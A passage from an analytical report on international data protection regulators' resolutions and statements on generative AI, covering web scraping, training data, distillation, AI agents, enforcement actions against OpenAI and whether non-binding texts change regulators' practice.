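At a conference panel in April 2024 with the British, Canadian, Australian and Guernsey regulators, MUSA's representative argued that social media companies are victims of scraping. The representative said regulators should therefore focus on the scrapers and the markets where they sell data, and should not treat scraping as a breach by the company that hosts the data. This account comes from *MUSA+IEWG Panel at the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024 (GPS24)* (2024), a summary by Venable, the law firm that represented MUSA on the panel.

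In the concluding statement, the authorities maintained that hosts must guard their sites and that mass scraping can be a reportable breach. They added a warning to commercial scrapers but said that neither statement was primarily for them. There is a practical case for focusing on hosts, since a regulator can easily find Meta but may never find an anonymous scraper in another country. This focus works less well for AI training, where the company that ends up with the data is often as large and well known as the host.

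The draft EU guidelines of 2026 place more of the responsibility on developers. The European Data Protection Board tells them not to scrape websites whose operators clearly oppose it, for example through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should not copy. The Board adds that a missing robots.txt file does not mean that people have consented.

Small firms complain instead that they can't afford the defences of a global platform. The authorities answer that many small firms also hold a lot of personal data, and that bot detection, rate limits and CAPTCHAs can be fairly cheap. A firm can also hire a specialist, though it remains responsible for the result. If it still can't protect the information, it should publish less of it, or less sensitive information. This position is consistent, but publishing less has a drawback for a small forum whose main attraction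 is that anyone can read it.

Rate limits that stop data thieves may also block researchers. The authorities acknowledge the value of research that uses scraped data, and note that EU law sometimes requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access. They recommend that hosts provide lawful access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software request data directly, so that the host can check who is asking and keep a record. But they warn that some privacy laws make no exception for research, and others make only a limited one.

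An API protects users better than open scraping, but unless the law requires access, it lets the host decide which researchers to admit. This is a serious drawback for anyone whose research might embarrass the host, and the authorities do not address it.

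## What the authorities did with their commitments

In the 2023 resolution, the GPA's members committed to considering an interim report for 2024 and further documents for 2025, sharing information about generative AI, and coordinating enforcement. They wrote the report, adopted several more resolutions, and shared a fair amount of information. Their record on enforcement is more mixed. Regulators in many countries acted against AI companies, but they mostly coordinated with colleagues in their own country or region.

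### The interim report of 2024

In 2024 the AIWG asked its members how they were putting the resolution into practice. Sixteen authorities from 13 countries and territories replied, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members*. Only two of them, Canada's federal regulator and Japan's PPC, belong to the G7 roundtable, although the report also covers work by the CNIL, the ICO and the EDPS. Its latest entries date from July 2024. (The Global Privacy Assembly's *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists an interim report on generative AI for the 2025 meeting, so the group may have planned an update.)

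The AIWG describes guidance from eleven places and often notes which of the resolution's principles it covers. South Korea's guidance covers all of them, and New Zealand's covers all except people's rights over their data. These comparisons make the resolution look more influential than it was, because everything in the entries for Guernsey, Japan and New Zealand is older than the resolution. Those authorities must have reached similar conclusions without it.

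Kenya provides the clearest sign of the GPA resolution's influence. Its regulator advises organisations that use generative AI to follow international standards, and specifically names the resolution as one.

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial regulators published joint principles on generative AI in December 2023, two months after the resolution. The principles cover much of the same ground in Canadian terms, such as "openness" for transparency. The resolution's influence is harder to judge in this case, because the federal regulator had also co-sponsored it and the two texts may reflect the same thinking.

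Some authorities also gave organisations direct help. The CNIL supported eight AI projects in public services and three companies for several months each, and Ontario's regulator advised a few public institutions. The authorities reported that organisations often struggle to understand both the technology and how existing law applies to it. General principles can only partly solve this problem. The CNIL's how-to sheets on building training datasets, which cover questions such as when a developer may reuse old data, are probably more useful to an engineer.

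### The 2025 resolution on training data

The GPA adopted no resolutions on generative AI in 2024. The EDPS's *International Conferences* lists four from that year's meeting in Jersey, on certification, neurotechnology, the assembly's own rules, and Data Free Flow with Trust, the programme behind the G7 roundtable.

In Seoul in September 2025, the GPA returned to the subject with its *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data*, which deals with training AI models. Australia's regulator proposed it. The regulator had helped draft the scraping statement but had not sponsored the 2023 resolution. The 15 co-sponsors included four roundtable members: the Canadian, French and Italian authorities and the EDPS. Seven members had sponsored or co-sponsored the 2023 resolution.

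Much of the 2025 resolution repeats the earlier one, but the GPA goes further on three points.

The first concerns publicly accessible data. The GPA says regulators and companies must always judge the legal basis for using it in light of people's reasonable expectations of privacy. For example, a developer cannot justify training on the Canadian gardening forum member's post mentioning his back operation merely by showing that anyone could read it. The developer must also ask whether a man writing to fellow gardeners would expect a company to train a chatbot on his words. In 2023 the GPA mentioned reasonable expectations only in connection with the purposes of using data.

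The GPA also wants developers to consider whether they could train the model without personal data. The 2023 resolution already allowed training on such data only if the system's purpose required it, and the new text makes this test more concrete. A chatbot can answer questions about pruning roses without anyone's name or medical history, so the developer could remove those details before training. A developer that can't avoid personal data entirely should look for ways to use less, such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

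The third point is distillation, which usually means training a new model on the output of an existing one. This often costs much less than starting from scratch. If the first model has memorised details of the man's operation and outputs them, the second can learn them even though its developer never visited the forum. The GPA notes "with concern" that companies distil personal data from models without an appropriate legal basis, but it does so only in the preamble and sets no separate rule for distillation. The second model's developer would have to work out its duties from the general principles. The first model's developer should have safeguards that detect and prevent attempts to extract personal data.

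The members' commitments in the resolution are fairly general. The members agree to promote the principles, share news of their work, and coordinate enforcement so that developers face a consistent standard. They set no deadlines and ask for no progress report. They also note that regulators have limited resources compared with the companies they supervise.

### The Rome statement and the American abstention

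The GPA's new resolution cites the 2023 resolution as the source of members' commitment to enforce privacy law on generative AI. It also cites the Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI, which the G7 roundtable adopted in Rome on 11 October 2024. The GPA uses the Rome statement in discussing who should regulate AI, to support the claim that DPAs are at the forefront of shaping data governance and should work with other authorities. It does not use the statement to support any of the duties on developers.

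The preamble also repeats, with small changes, an older sentence from the roundtable's Tokyo statement about current laws applying to AI. The GPA had already used that wording in 2023, so the sentence probably came from the GPA's earlier text and not directly from the G7's. The resolution cites neither statement on scraping, although the GPA again objects to the large-scale collection of public data and the Australian sponsor had signed both statements.

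The resolution records at the end that the FTC abstained, but gives no reasons. The abstention limits what the resolution can achieve, since many of the largest AI developers are American companies. The FTC will also chair the next roundtable, in 2027, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, a news agency report from June 2026.

### AI agents

By 2026 both forums had moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. If someone connects an agent to her email account and asks it to arrange a family holiday, for example, it would read messages from relatives who may not know it exists.

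The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities discussed AI agents at their roundtable in Paris in June. In their communiqué, they named four possible problems: the agents' autonomy, their complicated supply chains, automated decisions, and the shrinking role of people. They promised only to keep sharing information. They could have gone further, since they adopted a full statement on age assurance (checking that users are old enough for a service) at the same meeting.

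The GPA went further and adopted a resolution on agentic AI in Brussels in November, according to the CNIL's *AI and Education*. The order of events resembles that of 2023, when the roundtable took up generative AI in June and the GPA followed in October. But the GPA was interested in agents before the Paris meeting, so the order does not show that the G7 set the agenda again. The assembly in Seoul in September 2025 already had "a strong focus on agentic AI", according to *Reflections from the 47th Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul* by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association.

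The members in Seoul had also adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Canada's regulator submitted it for the AIWG, with the CNIL and the EDPS among the co-sponsors. In remarks published in April by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), Dufresne said the resolution would become more relevant with agentic AI. That seems right, because a bank clerk can review a computer's advice on one loan, but nobody can review every small choice an agent makes while working through an inbox.

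The Brussels meeting also produced a resolution on AI in education, with eleven principles and six commitments. The principles cover procurement, which matters because schools usually buy AI tools from outside companies and depend on the contract to control what happens to pupils' data. The GPA encourages its members to turn the resolution into more detailed guidelines and stresses the need for a legal framework on AI in schools.

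### Shared information and coordinated enforcement

The authorities have shared information mainly through surveys, meetings and lists. Examples include the AIWG's interim report and a repository of the G7 authorities' enforcement cases that Japan's PPC was setting up in 2026. The repository should save regulators time, although it covers only cases that are already public.

Some of the AIWG's plans lacked volunteers. In 2023 the GPA had asked companies to let outside auditors examine their models. The AIWG wanted to explore how regulators could audit AI themselves, but GPA records from 2025 show that no authority had yet agreed to lead the project.

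On enforcement, the interim report gives a good picture of the first year or so:

| Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|
| Japan's PPC | Told OpenAI in June 2023 to protect sensitive data in training and to explain in Japanese why it uses personal information |
| Ibero-American Network of Data Protection Authorities | Began a coordinated action on ChatGPT in August 2023 |
| Several EU authorities | Investigated ChatGPT and coordinated through the European Data Protection Board |
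| Canada's federal regulator and three provincial ones | Investigated ChatGPT jointly after a complaint |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission | Fined OpenAI about €2,400 for failing to report a data breach, inspected six AI companies and recommended improvements |

All five acted on OpenAI, and three coordinated their work within a country, a region or a group of countries with close ties. The table does not show the worldwide coordination that the GPA had called for. This was perhaps to be expected, since regulators in the EU or in Canada already have procedures for working together, and the GPA can't give them new legal powers to exchange evidence with the rest of the world.

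South Korea's €2,400 fine was trivial for OpenAI, but its size understates what the regulator did. The regulator also inspected OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn Technologies. Based on those inspections, it recommended in March 2024 that the companies better protect items such as credit card numbers in training data, tell users when staff might read their conversations, and let users choose how their data is used.

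### The Italian and Canadian cases

Italy's action on ChatGPT and Canada's investigation of OpenAI both began before any of the 2023 texts existed. In their Tokyo statement, the G7 regulators mentioned the Garante's temporary suspension of ChatGPT as a warning to other companies, so the Italian case influenced the statement and was not a result of it.

Since 15 February 2024, when OpenAI acquired a single establishment in the EU, its cross-border cases have gone through the "one-stop shop", in which one country's authority takes the lead. A European Data Protection Board task force coordinated work on possible infringements that had ended by that date, and it reported in May 2024. These procedures are binding under EU law, so the authorities would have had to use them even without a GPA resolution.

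The Canadian regulators began investigating OpenAI in spring 2023 and published their findings in 2026. They applied four Canadian privacy laws and found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information. Their reasoning resembles that of the 2025 resolution because they also did not assume that public data was free to use, and they considered what people would have expected. But Canada's federal regulator co-sponsored that resolution during the investigation and may have brought its own reasoning to the GPA, so the resemblance does not show that the resolution affected the findings.

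### The statement on AI-generated images

In a joint statement of 23 February 2026, the authorities addressed AI systems that make realistic images and videos of real people without their knowledge and consent, including intimate and defamatory ones (EDPS, *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, 2026). The signatories were especially concerned about children and about image generators built into popular social media platforms.

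Sixty-one authorities supported the statement, compared with twelve for the first scraping statement and sixteen for the second. The subject may partly explain the difference, since nearly everyone can agree that a company should not help strangers make fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl, while the legal duties of a website that others scrape are much more open to dispute. Still, fewer than half of the authorities in the GPA supported the statement.

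Four months later in Paris, the G7 authorities took note of efforts by "some" authorities to act against such images and to remind developers of the law, but did not name the February statement. "Take note" is among the weaker phrases used in communiqués. The G7 authorities used a warmer word, "welcomed", for Japan's repository of cases.

### Do non-binding texts change anything?

A sceptic could say that the authorities would have done almost all of this anyway. The Italian and Canadian cases began before the commitments, and much of the guidance in the interim report predates the resolution it is supposed to implement. Regulators also use the law, rather than these commitments, when they want a company to change its practices.

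In a recent example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the basis for its successful objection to training AI on private messages. Its December 2026 statement on the matter threatened further action where necessary and reported that several companies had made promises about sensitive information such as health data. The statement did not mention the GPA or the G7, and a resolution would add little pressure on a company that already faces a possible GDPR fine.

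The best argument for non-binding texts is that they help regulators read their binding laws in the same way. Most privacy laws do not mention AI training, so each authority has to decide what words like "purpose" and "necessary" mean for a language model. If a hundred authorities do this separately, they will waste time and give companies conflicting answers. A shared text gives them a common starting point, which is most useful to an authority with few staff and no ChatGPT case of its own. Kenya's reliance on the 2023 resolution is consistent with this. Guernsey's commissioner, Brent Homan, made a similar point to Guernsey Press after the Brussels meeting, saying that international work gives a small authority access to expertise and early warning of new risks. His authority had just joined the GPA's executive committee, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but his point is reasonable.

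On this evidence, the sceptic is mostly right about enforcement against large companies. The case against the sceptic is stronger on guidance, especially outside the G7, but it rests on only a few examples. Regulators with similar laws could easily have written similar lists of principles on their own, so a regulator's decision or a court judgment that used one of the texts to decide what a law means would be much better evidence.

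Differences in law also limit how far authorities can share an interpretation. The four Canadian regulators considered the same facts about OpenAI but split over express consent because Quebec's law has different rules. Authorities on different continents, whose laws differ much more, can agree fully on a resolution and still give the same company different answers.
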